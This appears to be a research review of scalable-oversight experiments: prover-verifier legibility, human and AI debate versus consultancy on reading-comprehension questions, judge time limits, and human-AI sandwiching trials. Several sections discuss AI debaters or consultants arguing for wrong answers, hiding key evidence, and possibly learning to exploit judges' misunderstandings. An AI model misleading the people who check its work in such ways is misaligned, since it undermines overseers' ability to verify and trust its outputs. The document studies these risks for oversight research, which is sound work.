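*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a solution format on 80 people. Every step restated whatever a reader needed to check it, which made the solutions about three times as long as ordinary ones. Participants rated this format more useful and easier to use, but they judged 62% of its solutions correctly, against 68% for the ordinary format, a difference that could be due to chance. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure.

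Length explains less of the helpful prover's results. In a worked example from OpenAI, the starting model's solution has about 20 words, while the helpful prover's has about 90 after the first round and 70 after the fifth. If the example is typical, contractors judged the final helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, even though they were longer. The drop in length after the first round might still explain some of the improvement between rounds.

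A supervisor with too much to read will find a long solution harder to check, and the contractors' errors are evidence of that. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning itself became harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under a time limit is only one of many ways to measure legibility. Giving contractors time in proportion to a solution's length, or comparing solutions of equal length, would help to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the reasoning.

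The labels could also have lowered the correctness-only model's results, because a contractor who rejected bad reasoning that reached the right number was marked wrong. In the sample task, the solution includes "since the pink frog is a green toad" and still reaches the correct total of 260 pounds. A contractor could excuse that as clumsy wording, but could not excuse a real error of reasoning. Such errors may have been most common in the correctness-only model's solutions that reached the right answer, since nothing in its training discouraged them. If a fifth of its right answers relied on invalid steps, a perfect judge of whole solutions would score only 90%. Kirchner and colleagues did not have people mark the reasoning separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

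The choice of problems may have put the correctness-only model at a further disadvantage. The researchers needed both correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, so they left out problems on which all of a model's 128 attempts were right or all were wrong. This removed about a third of the problems in each round. A problem that a model solves 95% of the time will almost always pass this filter, while one that it solves 99.9% of the time will pass in about one case in eight. The filter therefore removes mostly easy problems for a strong model and more of the hard ones for a weak model. If the researchers applied it to each model separately, contractors faced harder problems when they judged the correctness-only model than when they judged the starting model.

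The helpful prover was also stronger than the starting model, so the filter should have made its problems harder too. This makes it more impressive that contractors judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The comparison between the helpful prover and the correctness-only model is less secure, because the correctness-only model was stronger still. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the results by how often each model solved the problem, and found that human accuracy fell most on problems that the correctness-only model could not reliably solve. But problems that defeat a strong model are likely to be harder than those that defeat a weak one, so this sorting does not equalise difficulty. Limiting the comparison to problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed would equalise it.

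## Debate experiments in which judges had the source text and a clock

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two debate experiments with a countdown like the one in the 45-second test, but their judges could read an argument for each of two answers. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judges could search the story before time ran out. The arguments did not make them more accurate in either experiment.

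### Ninety seconds with the story

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for the answers they were assigned. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, and the writer could attach one to three snippets (quotations of up to 250 characters from the story). The researchers did not tell the writers which answer was correct. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The two sides wrote independently, so neither argument replied to the other.

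The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. Starting the timer revealed the whole story. When the time ran out, they had 30 more seconds to settle on an answer. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, and the story with snippets and arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to the highlighted passage in the story. They found out after every question whether they had been right.

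Judges were most accurate with snippets and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. The study's appendix splits the results by how the researchers picked the wrong option. They looked for options that at least three of five hurried readers had chosen, or that more than half of the unhurried readers had called the most tempting. About half of the questions met both criteria.

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
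|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The top row is not an overall average, but the three conditions rank in the same order in every row. Snippets raised scores by 3.8 to 9.8 points, and adding arguments then lowered them by 1.6 to 4.6. The researchers concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. The judges had room to improve, since Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers reached 89.1% on hard questions by majority vote, with four options per question.

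Whether debate helped also depends on the comparison. The null result concerns only whether the advocates' arguments helped judges who already had the snippets. The advocates chose those snippets, so these judges had already received part of a debate. Compared with the story alone, snippets and arguments together added 3.7 points in the top row, 1.0 in the second and 5.2 in the third.

The snippets may have helped mainly by saving time, since they led workers straight to the relevant passages. Workers took a median of 69 seconds with the story alone and 54 seconds with snippets. If the benefit came mainly from saving time, it should shrink when judges have more time to search.

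### Five minutes and a reply

In the single-turn study, neither side had a chance to expose the other's mistakes. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired new writers to attack the existing arguments. The researchers checked the counter-arguments for four of the stories and found that 90% of those supporting the correct answer, and 85% of those supporting the wrong one, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

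The judges were freelancers, and the researchers favoured applicants who had worked as teachers, writers or lawyers. They tried out 32 people in a pilot and kept the better half. In the main experiment, judges had five minutes to make a first judgement and five more to make a second after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the snippets without any arguments.

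Judges answered on a seven-point slider, where choosing the midpoint meant abstaining. Under the initial bonus scheme, judges who were less than 60% sure could expect to earn the most by abstaining. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said they did not like to appear indecisive. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75%.

| Bonus scheme | Judgement | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
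|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Abstain below 60% | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Abstain below 60% | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | Second | Yes, with counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75% | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Abstain below 75% | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
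| Abstain below 75% | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | Second | Yes, with counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Leaving out abstentions, the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the bonus scheme on how often judges were right. Under the 60% scheme, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong, but not significantly so. The reported statistics imply that only 13 judges contributed to the analysis, so it could easily have missed a difference of two or three points in either direction.

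Paying judges to abstain did little to improve the answers they gave. Without arguments, 81% of these first answers were correct under the 60% scheme and 82% under the 75% scheme. Judges abstained more under the 75% scheme, so the share of questions they answered correctly fell by 11.5 percentage points, while the share they answered wrongly fell by only 3.4. With arguments, those shares fell by 12.2 and 7.1 points, and accuracy on the questions they still answered rose from 78% to 82%. Reading both sides may have helped judges notice which questions to skip, but the difference could also be due to chance, or to practice, because the stricter scheme came later.

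The researchers suspected that reading comprehension was an especially difficult test of debate because some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. When they read a sample of the arguments, they noticed that if the story plainly supported one answer, the advocate for that answer could cite facts, while the opponent had to mislead. On questions of interpretation, both answers were partly defensible, so the two arguments were more evenly matched. A judge who sides with the better argument on such a question may still disagree with the reference label.

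### Whether the clock caused the null result

Pilot judging for Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study gives some evidence that a lack of reading time was not why the arguments failed. A separate group of crowdworkers did this judging, and in the first round they had 60 seconds. Several of those who saw arguments complained that this was too short to read them, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions. Accuracy barely rose. In the third round they compared 90 seconds with 120, and workers tended to do slightly worse with 120. Longer limits helped most when workers had the story and no arguments.

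Between rounds, the judges also gained practice, and the writers saw which of their arguments had succeeded before they wrote more. Comparing 60 seconds in the first round with 120 in the third would therefore mix the effect of time with that of more polished arguments on both sides. Comparing limits within a round avoids this problem, but those limits were only 30 seconds apart.

Even 120 seconds gave judges little time for the amount of text. Two arguments of maximum length total roughly 170 words, and the average number of snippets, also at maximum length, would add about 200. At Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed, a judge would need about 93 seconds to read all this once, without looking at the story. Many arguments and snippets were shorter, but judges also had to compare the two sides and check their claims.

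The pilot for the two-turn study shows how long judges take without a time limit. They first saw the snippets, with or without arguments, and had no access to the story. The 16 judges whom Parrish and colleagues kept took a median of 73 seconds to make this first judgement, and a quarter of their responses took more than 101 seconds. They then spent a median of 56 more seconds on the second round of material and 117 seconds once they could see the story. Many of these judges would have run out of time under a 90-second limit that covered both reading the arguments and searching the story.

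Most workers in the main single-turn experiment answered before the 90-second limit, taking a median of 57 seconds when they had arguments. They had a reason to hurry because they were paid 15 cents per question, plus another 40 cents for a correct answer. Assuming more questions were available and ignoring the time spent reading the question, a worker who took 57 seconds and was right 72% of the time would make almost $28 an hour. Taking the full 90 seconds would reduce this to $22, even if every answer were correct. A countdown can also lead people to skim from the start, even if they finish before it ends.

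The two-turn study is better evidence that the time limit was not the main problem. Parrish and colleagues set the limit at five minutes, roughly the time slower pilot judges took to read the first arguments plus the time they took to consult the story. Most judges should therefore have had time for both, and the arguments still did not help.

However, the longer limit made the arguments less necessary. In five minutes an average reader can read about 1,200 words, nearly a quarter of a typical story, and the snippets showed judges where to look. The researchers had also selected the judges who did best in the pilot after consulting the story, and these judges probably needed the arguments least. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges in both studies learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention.

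When a single timer covers both the arguments and the story, giving judges longer to think about the arguments also gives them longer to find the answer unaided. Experimenters could avoid this by using separate timers, for example allowing judges unlimited time with the arguments but 90 seconds with the story.

The debates may also have been too short. Michael and colleagues point out that a debater who faces only one reply, or none, has less reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute later, and that the judges in the 2022 studies could not ask questions. In their own longer debates, where the story was hidden from the judges, judges were more accurate than in consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater spoke three times, and human judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6%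 after it. Both experiments differ from the 2022 studies in several other ways, so they cannot show that the extra turns caused the better results.

### Why comparing fast and slow workers cannot settle it

In the single-turn study, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. This result compares different people, whose speed depends partly on their ability, so it doesn't show whether extra time would have helped.

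Data can show no link between time and accuracy even when every worker benefits from more time. For example, a worker who is good at searching a text might be right 75% of the time after 50 seconds and 85% after 80 seconds, but usually stop at 50. Another worker might be right 60% of the time after 50 seconds and 75% after 80, and usually stop at 80. Both would score 75%, although each would be less accurate if they worked faster.

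In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) briefly showed participants a display of red and blue dots and asked which colour was more common. They used a statistical model to estimate separately how quickly each person gathered evidence and how much evidence they required before answering. People who scored higher on either measure were more accurate, but only the amount of evidence required, a measure of caution, was clearly associated with slower answers. Slower people were more accurate overall in this task, with a correlation of 0.57.

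Spending longer on a question can also go with lower accuracy. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, gave three reasoning tests and a science test to 2,640 applicants to German medical schools, with no time limit. Faster answers were generally more likely to be correct, but slower answers were more likely to be correct on harder questions and among weaker test-takers. These opposite patterns can cancel out in an average across questions of varying difficulty and people of varying ability.

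In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) found no consistent relationship between response time and accuracy across 29 datasets from cognitive tasks, even when they compared each person's slower answers with the same person's faster ones. People may spend longer on a question because it is difficult. Yet the 2020 preprint, *Speed accuracy tradeoff?*, reports that time limits consistently reduced accuracy. Time limits can therefore reduce accuracy even when the time people choose to take is only weakly related to it. To measure how much limits reduce judges' accuracy, experimenters have to assign them at random and include some that are long enough for judges to finish thinking.

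### Distrust, length and extra snippets

Some judges ignored the arguments. Parrish and colleagues surveyed workers who had completed at least ten questions in each condition, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they mistrusted and ignored them, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers the researchers could not classify. Workers who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

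Distrust was reasonable, since one of the two arguments always supported a wrong answer and the workers learned after each question whether they had been misled. But a worker who ignores both arguments is in effect in the snippets-only condition. If 21 in 91 did this, any benefit from reading the arguments would appear at about three-quarters of its true size, which could hide a small benefit but not a large one.

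The researchers wondered whether deliberately showing people misleading arguments is the wrong approach. They also pointed out that language models already produce misleading explanations, which may do more harm when nobody warns the reader.

Workers who did read the arguments tended to favour the longer one. Compared with workers who had only the story, they chose an answer 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument. Each additional snippet added 4.2 points, or 2.8 when workers saw snippets without arguments. Arguments for correct and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length did not indicate which answer was right.

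Time pressure may have strengthened this preference. *Ubiquitous Working* describes a theory of persuasion in which people who are short of time rely more on simple cues and less on thorough analysis. But several judges in the two-turn study also reported choosing the answer with the more detailed case in a pilot with no time limit for reading the arguments. Some of the preference may have been justified, since a longer case may contain better evidence and the researchers did not vary length independently of content.

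The writers could exploit the judges' preference for longer arguments with more quotations only a little, because they were limited to 500 characters and three snippets. An AI debater trained to persuade such judges would learn to use all the space it had. Experimenters could remove both cues by requiring the two sides to write the same amount and quote the same number of passages.

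## Debate experiments in which judges never saw the source text

Debate did much better in two later studies, which took questions from the same dataset but never showed judges the story. Michael and colleagues mainly used people as debaters, and Khan and colleagues used language models. Neither paper reports a time limit for judges, and both mainly compare debate with consultancy.

### Student debaters and a price on each round

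Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions at New York University between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants were twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

The judge began each debate by stating how likely each answer seemed. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. Between rounds the judge could ask questions and revise the probabilities, which the debaters could see. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The interface highlighted quotes that matched the story word for word, so debaters could not invent them, though they could still choose them misleadingly.

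Judges could take as long as they liked over each round. Participants logged in when it suited them, and in one published transcript the judge apologises for a lapse the week before. The scoring rule limited judges by penalising extra rounds. Each judge scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who assigned the correct answer a probability of 50% loses 1 point, while one who assigned it 1% loses 6.6. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe.

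The second term deducts 0.05 from the judge's score for each round, so a judge should continue only if they expect to learn enough from another round to make up for the deduction. A judge who is 90% sure, and whose confidence matches their accuracy, can expect to score −0.47 by stopping. Reaching 92% would raise this to −0.40, a gain of more than the 0.05 deducted. A judge who is 99.5% sure should stop, because even complete certainty would add less than 0.05. The deduction is per round, not per minute, so taking longer to reread and think doesn't lower the score.

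The price was also symbolic. The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever they scored and ranked them on a leaderboard.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

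A judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges beat that score only in debates between people. In the other three conditions, they were right far more often than chance, but they lost more points to extra rounds and overconfident mistakes than they gained.

When people argued, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The data fit a true advantage of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. When GPT-4 argued, the two formats did not differ significantly. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. Its debates contained about 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in debates between people, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes.

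The 84% is 8.5 points below the researchers' estimated ceiling of 92.5%. *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023), a set of slides covering the project, attributes the result to many months of intensive effort and suggests that little easy improvement may be left on this dataset.

The researchers' own analysis of mistakes gives a little more reason for hope. Their percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates between people. In six of these, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In two more, the judge switched sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. If continuing had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have been about 90%. The researchers had expected the 0.05 penalty to be low enough to prevent early stopping, and they suspect that the effort of judging another round, which they had not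 accounted for, also discouraged judges from continuing. In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to make good use of evidence in the story.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the four conditions in parallel. They began collecting debates between people in February, but developed the consultancy format only in June and added GPT-4 in July, while some participants came and went. Judges were already experienced at judging debates when they started learning how to question a consultant. This may have favoured debate, although their general experience by then may have favoured consultancy. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the advantage of debate was still significant, but barely (*p* = 0.0487). That adjustment accounts for who judged each session but not for how much practice they had had.

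### Trained crowdworkers and AI debaters

Khan and colleagues replaced the student debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. For each speech, the model wrote 16 versions, and a second copy without access to the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers call this best-of-16 sampling.

The researchers recruited 30 crowdworkers and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the right answers afterwards. The next week, the workers judged hard questions without feedback. The researchers then kept 21, dropping those who agreed least with the other workers and those who wrote poor explanations. They did not select on accuracy because they wanted a procedure that would work when nobody knows the answers. Ranking the workers by accuracy gave much the same order.

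The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements over four weeks. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words per transcript. Each debater could use up to 150 words per speech, and a lone consultant up to 300. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified. Unlike Michael and colleagues, the researchers ran all their formats at the same time and varied which judge saw which question in which format.

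Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People with no help were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 different questions, so debate's 28-point gain over unaided judgement is approximate.

Each format had a static version, in which judges read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which they could comment and ask questions between rounds. Debate beat consultancy in both (*p* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.048), but asking questions did not make debate judges any more accurate. The researchers found this surprising, since questions let judges steer the debaters towards whatever they are unsure about. It also seems to conflict with the pilot debates of Michael and colleagues, which went badly when judges could not intervene. Those pilots ended when both debaters agreed to stop, often too soon, because honest debaters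 overestimated how clear their case was. A fixed length of three rounds prevents debaters from stopping too soon, even when the judge can't ask questions.

The appendices describe the judging website, the training and the pay in detail, but mention no time limit and don't report how long judgements took. The paper reports over a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgements across all its phases, which suggests an average of at least nine minutes per judgement if the hours cover all of them. Reading a 900-word transcript at Brysbaert's average speed takes about four minutes. The workers earned $35 an hour, so unlike the judges in the single-turn study, they had no financial reason to rush.

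Judges in the debates also had a fair idea of when they were right. In static debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 95–98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so the improvement may come from averaging out bad debates as well as careless judges.

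### What changed after 2022

Nearly everything about the experiments changed at once.

| | The two 2022 studies | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text, for 90 seconds or for five minutes per judgement | Debaters' quotes only | Debaters' quotes only |
| Length of debate | One argument per side, or an argument and a reply | As many rounds as the judge wanted | Three rounds |
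| Questions from the judge | No | Yes | In the interactive version |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters; also GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling |
| Judges | Crowdworkers, then selected freelancers | The same people who debated | 21 trained and selected crowdworkers |
| Main comparison | The story and quotes without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time | One adviser, wrong half the time |

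Judges in the single-turn study who had the story for 90 seconds, along with quotes and arguments from both sides, were right about 70% of the time. Judges in the later studies had no access to the story and scored 84% and 88%. Hiding the story is the most obvious change, but it took information away from the judges, so it cannot directly explain their higher scores. Something else must have helped them, such as more time, better debaters or the stricter selection of questions.

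Hiding the story lowers the score that judges can reach without help, which gives debate more room to improve it, and forces judges to rely on the debaters. Carro and colleagues, reviewing the literature, report that when no text is hidden, debate has not consistently done better than letting judges answer directly.

Michael and colleagues suggest that longer debates may have helped too, but the only direct test of length, which used models as judges, gives this little support. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one round to six, accuracy was highest after one or two, and weaker judges got worse as debates went on. Nobody has randomly assigned human judges to short and long debates on these questions. The judges' questions are an unlikely explanation, because they added nothing in the one study that tested them.

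Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 in the first of the two later studies, but it did with GPT-4's successor in the second, probably because the successor was a better debater. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

The change of comparison matters as much as any of these other changes. A consultant argues for a wrong answer in half of all sessions, with no opponent to object. In the 2022 studies, judges in the comparison condition saw quotes supporting both answers, which is far more helpful. Debate could easily beat consultancy but fail to beat the 2022 comparison, even with the same judges and stories.

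Michael and colleagues fixed the consultant's error rate at 50% so that judges would start from even odds in both formats. They note that a model trained on human ratings may be right more often than that, which would change the comparison a great deal. Since judges accepted 40% of the human consultants' wrong answers, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of the right ones, if consultants had the right answer in exactly half the sessions. Now suppose that the adviser is right nine times in ten and that judges accept and reject at the same rates as before. Their accuracy would be

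0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 85%,

slightly above the 84% for debate. A judge who simply agreed with this adviser every time would score 90%.

Several researchers have criticised consultancy on these grounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that the format can be artificially weak when a consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. *Open consultancy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes letting the adviser choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to argue for, such an adviser should learn to pick them, and its choice alone would be useful evidence. Neither of the two human studies used an adviser like this.

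Ordinary consultancy is useful because it shows what happens when an adviser lies. In the example above, the judge still accepts 40% of the wrong answers, and the high accuracy comes entirely from the adviser's usual honesty. A supervisor who doesn't know how often a system lies has good reason to care about that 40%. The ten-point advantage in each study is therefore evidence that an opponent protects judges from a skilled liar, but it is not an estimate of how much debate would improve on a typical AI assistant.

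### Quotes without arguments

To reconcile the later results with those from 2022, we would need to know how well human judges do when they see only the two sides' quotes, without the arguments or the story. Michael and colleagues describe no such condition. Khan and colleagues tested one, but only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was much more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers concluded that free text mainly helps the side with the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

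This matches the pattern in the single-turn study, where human judges scored slightly lower when arguments accompanied the quotes, although that difference could have been due to chance. The two sets of results are compatible, since hearing from both sides may be much better than hearing from one or from nobody, even if the arguments themselves add little to well-chosen quotes. Consistent with this, 81% of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggests that some of debate's gains with hidden texts come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

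Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters because of what the consultants left out, not because they saw less of the text. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. In 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts, a dishonest consultant never gave the judge the key evidence. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of their consultancy errors. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the passage that the liar is hiding, and this would still be true if both sides could only quote.

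An experiment could settle the matter by generating one set of debates and randomly assigning human judges to read either the full transcripts or only the quotes. If both groups did equally well, debate would be useful mainly for finding the relevant passages in a large text, and less useful where there is nothing to quote. Khan and colleagues accept this limit. They write that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

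### Better debaters, better advisers

The best argument for debate in these studies rests on how judges' accuracy changes with the debaters' skill, rather than on how high it is. If judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, debate should keep working as AI systems improve. In the study by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. In consultancy, skill seems to help dishonest advisers most, whereas in debate the honest side can use the same skill to expose the lie.

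Those figures alone are weak evidence, since neither change was statistically significant. The gap between debate and consultancy moved by about 12 points in debate's favour, with a margin of error of about 16. GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than skill. When it argued for the wrong answer, it would sometimes give away the right one if asked to summarise the whole story, and judges learned to ask. Part of the 80% in AI consultancy may reflect this flaw, which a model better at deception would not have.

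Khan and colleagues examined the trend more systematically. They created 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models by changing how many drafts each could choose from and whether it could revise them after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and the researchers rated them on the Elo scale from chess, which they could do without an answer key. Every pair argued each question twice, swapping answers, so a high rating meant that a debater could win from either side.

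The researchers also rated each debater separately when it had the correct answer (*C*) and when it had the wrong one (*I*). On the Elo scale, when two copies of the same debater argue against each other, the expected judge accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400)).

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If practice added 100 points to both, judges would do no better. A difference of 200 points gives 76% accuracy, and 350 gives 88%. The researchers found that the difference grew as debaters became stronger overall. When they had copies of each debater argue on fresh questions, model judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. A developer who doesn't know any of the right answers could therefore get more accurate verdicts by training debaters to win.

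In consultancy, accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive, partly because of the format itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that judges agreed with stronger advisers more often and were less accurate as a result. Half of the assigned answers are wrong, so an adviser who always persuades the judge brings accuracy down to 50%. More generally, if judges side with the adviser in a share *W* of sessions, and *W* is at least one half, their accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − *W*. At 70% agreement, the limit is 80%. Khan and colleagues added the point at 100% agreement and 50% accuracy when they drew their trend line. The limit does not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since Khan and colleagues also found that choosing among more drafts helped advisers with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

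Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues had only selected the debaters' best drafts. Model judges were again more accurate with debaters trained to win, but their accuracy showed no such improvement with consultants trained to persuade.

There is much less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgements of debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human accuracy in these debates was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models, which supports the trend. But accuracy was about the same for both weaker models, even though Claude's expected win rate against GPT-3.5, based on their ratings, was 69%, compared with only 59% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude. The researchers took this as a sign that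 people and models find different things persuasive. The experiments also used different questions, which may explain some of the variation.

It is also unclear what made the stronger debaters better. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotes, while weaker ones more often invented quotes or repeated earlier ones. Better use of quotes favours the side whose answer the story supports. But a debater could instead get better at exploiting a judge's misunderstandings, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this would favour the truth.

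Both teams expected that debaters could lie better than theirs had. The language models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer, they sometimes conceded despite instructions not to. Michael and colleagues used practised human debaters, but warn that even these debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that work, or given up too soon. They argue that finding such strategies will require debaters trained much harder to win, including some that have never learned to be honest.

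## Experiments in which judges lack expertise and already hold beliefs

Most judges start near even odds when a debate is about a story they have never seen. People who judge questions about law, medicine or vaccines usually know or believe something already, and they have some idea of how much to trust an AI system. Any of this can raise or lower their accuracy, even if they never check an argument.

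### How a person and a model can beat both

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial, people who could chat with a language model did better on exam questions than either they or the model did alone. The techniques they reported included asking the model for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer, putting each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

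In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (*p* = 0.013). They were most accurate when they had sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that some of the gain may have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

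An invented example shows how well this rule can work. A person answers 100 two-option questions, knowing the answers to 40 and guessing the rest. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on those the person guesses.

| Correct answers | 40 questions the person knows | 60 questions the person doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
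| Model alone | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Person who answers if they know and otherwise defers | 40 | 45 | 85 |

The person scores 10 points higher than the model and 15 points higher than they would unaided, but they still accept all 15 of the model's mistakes on the questions they cannot answer. The rule's advantage over the model equals the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve. The rule would add only two points with a model that was right 95% of the time, and nothing if the person knew none of the answers.

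The transcripts don't prove that participants followed this rule. People probably ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra messages helped. But the rule could account for the size of the gain. The exam questions had four options, so if participants either knew an answer or guessed blindly, an unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when the researchers simply asked it each question. If it did equally well on the questions participants knew and those they didn't, the rule would give 43% + 57% × 0.572, or about 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. These assumptions are crude, and the model did better with more elaborate prompting, but the calculation gets this close without assuming that participants had any skill at catching the model's mistakes.

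On the story questions, by contrast, participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that the rule would have been little use to people who could not finish the story in five minutes. Several participants asked the model for a quote that contained the answer and then looked it up in the text. Nobody could check the model's claims against a source on the exam questions, because the researchers had banned web searches.

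Access to the model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' verdicts, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Their method treated the participants as independent, although all four had consulted the same model.

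Combining human and AI judgments can be more accurate than using either alone, even if neither party sees the other's work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and paid raters separately judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then replaced the AI system's verdict with the raters' vote on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident. The raters were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the system on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

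### Advice that is right three times in four

To make the rule less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on subjects people would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The 192 participants answered four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told participants the model was usually right but not always. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

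Unlike the consultant in most debate studies, this adviser gave its own answer, although nobody had trained it to be convincing.

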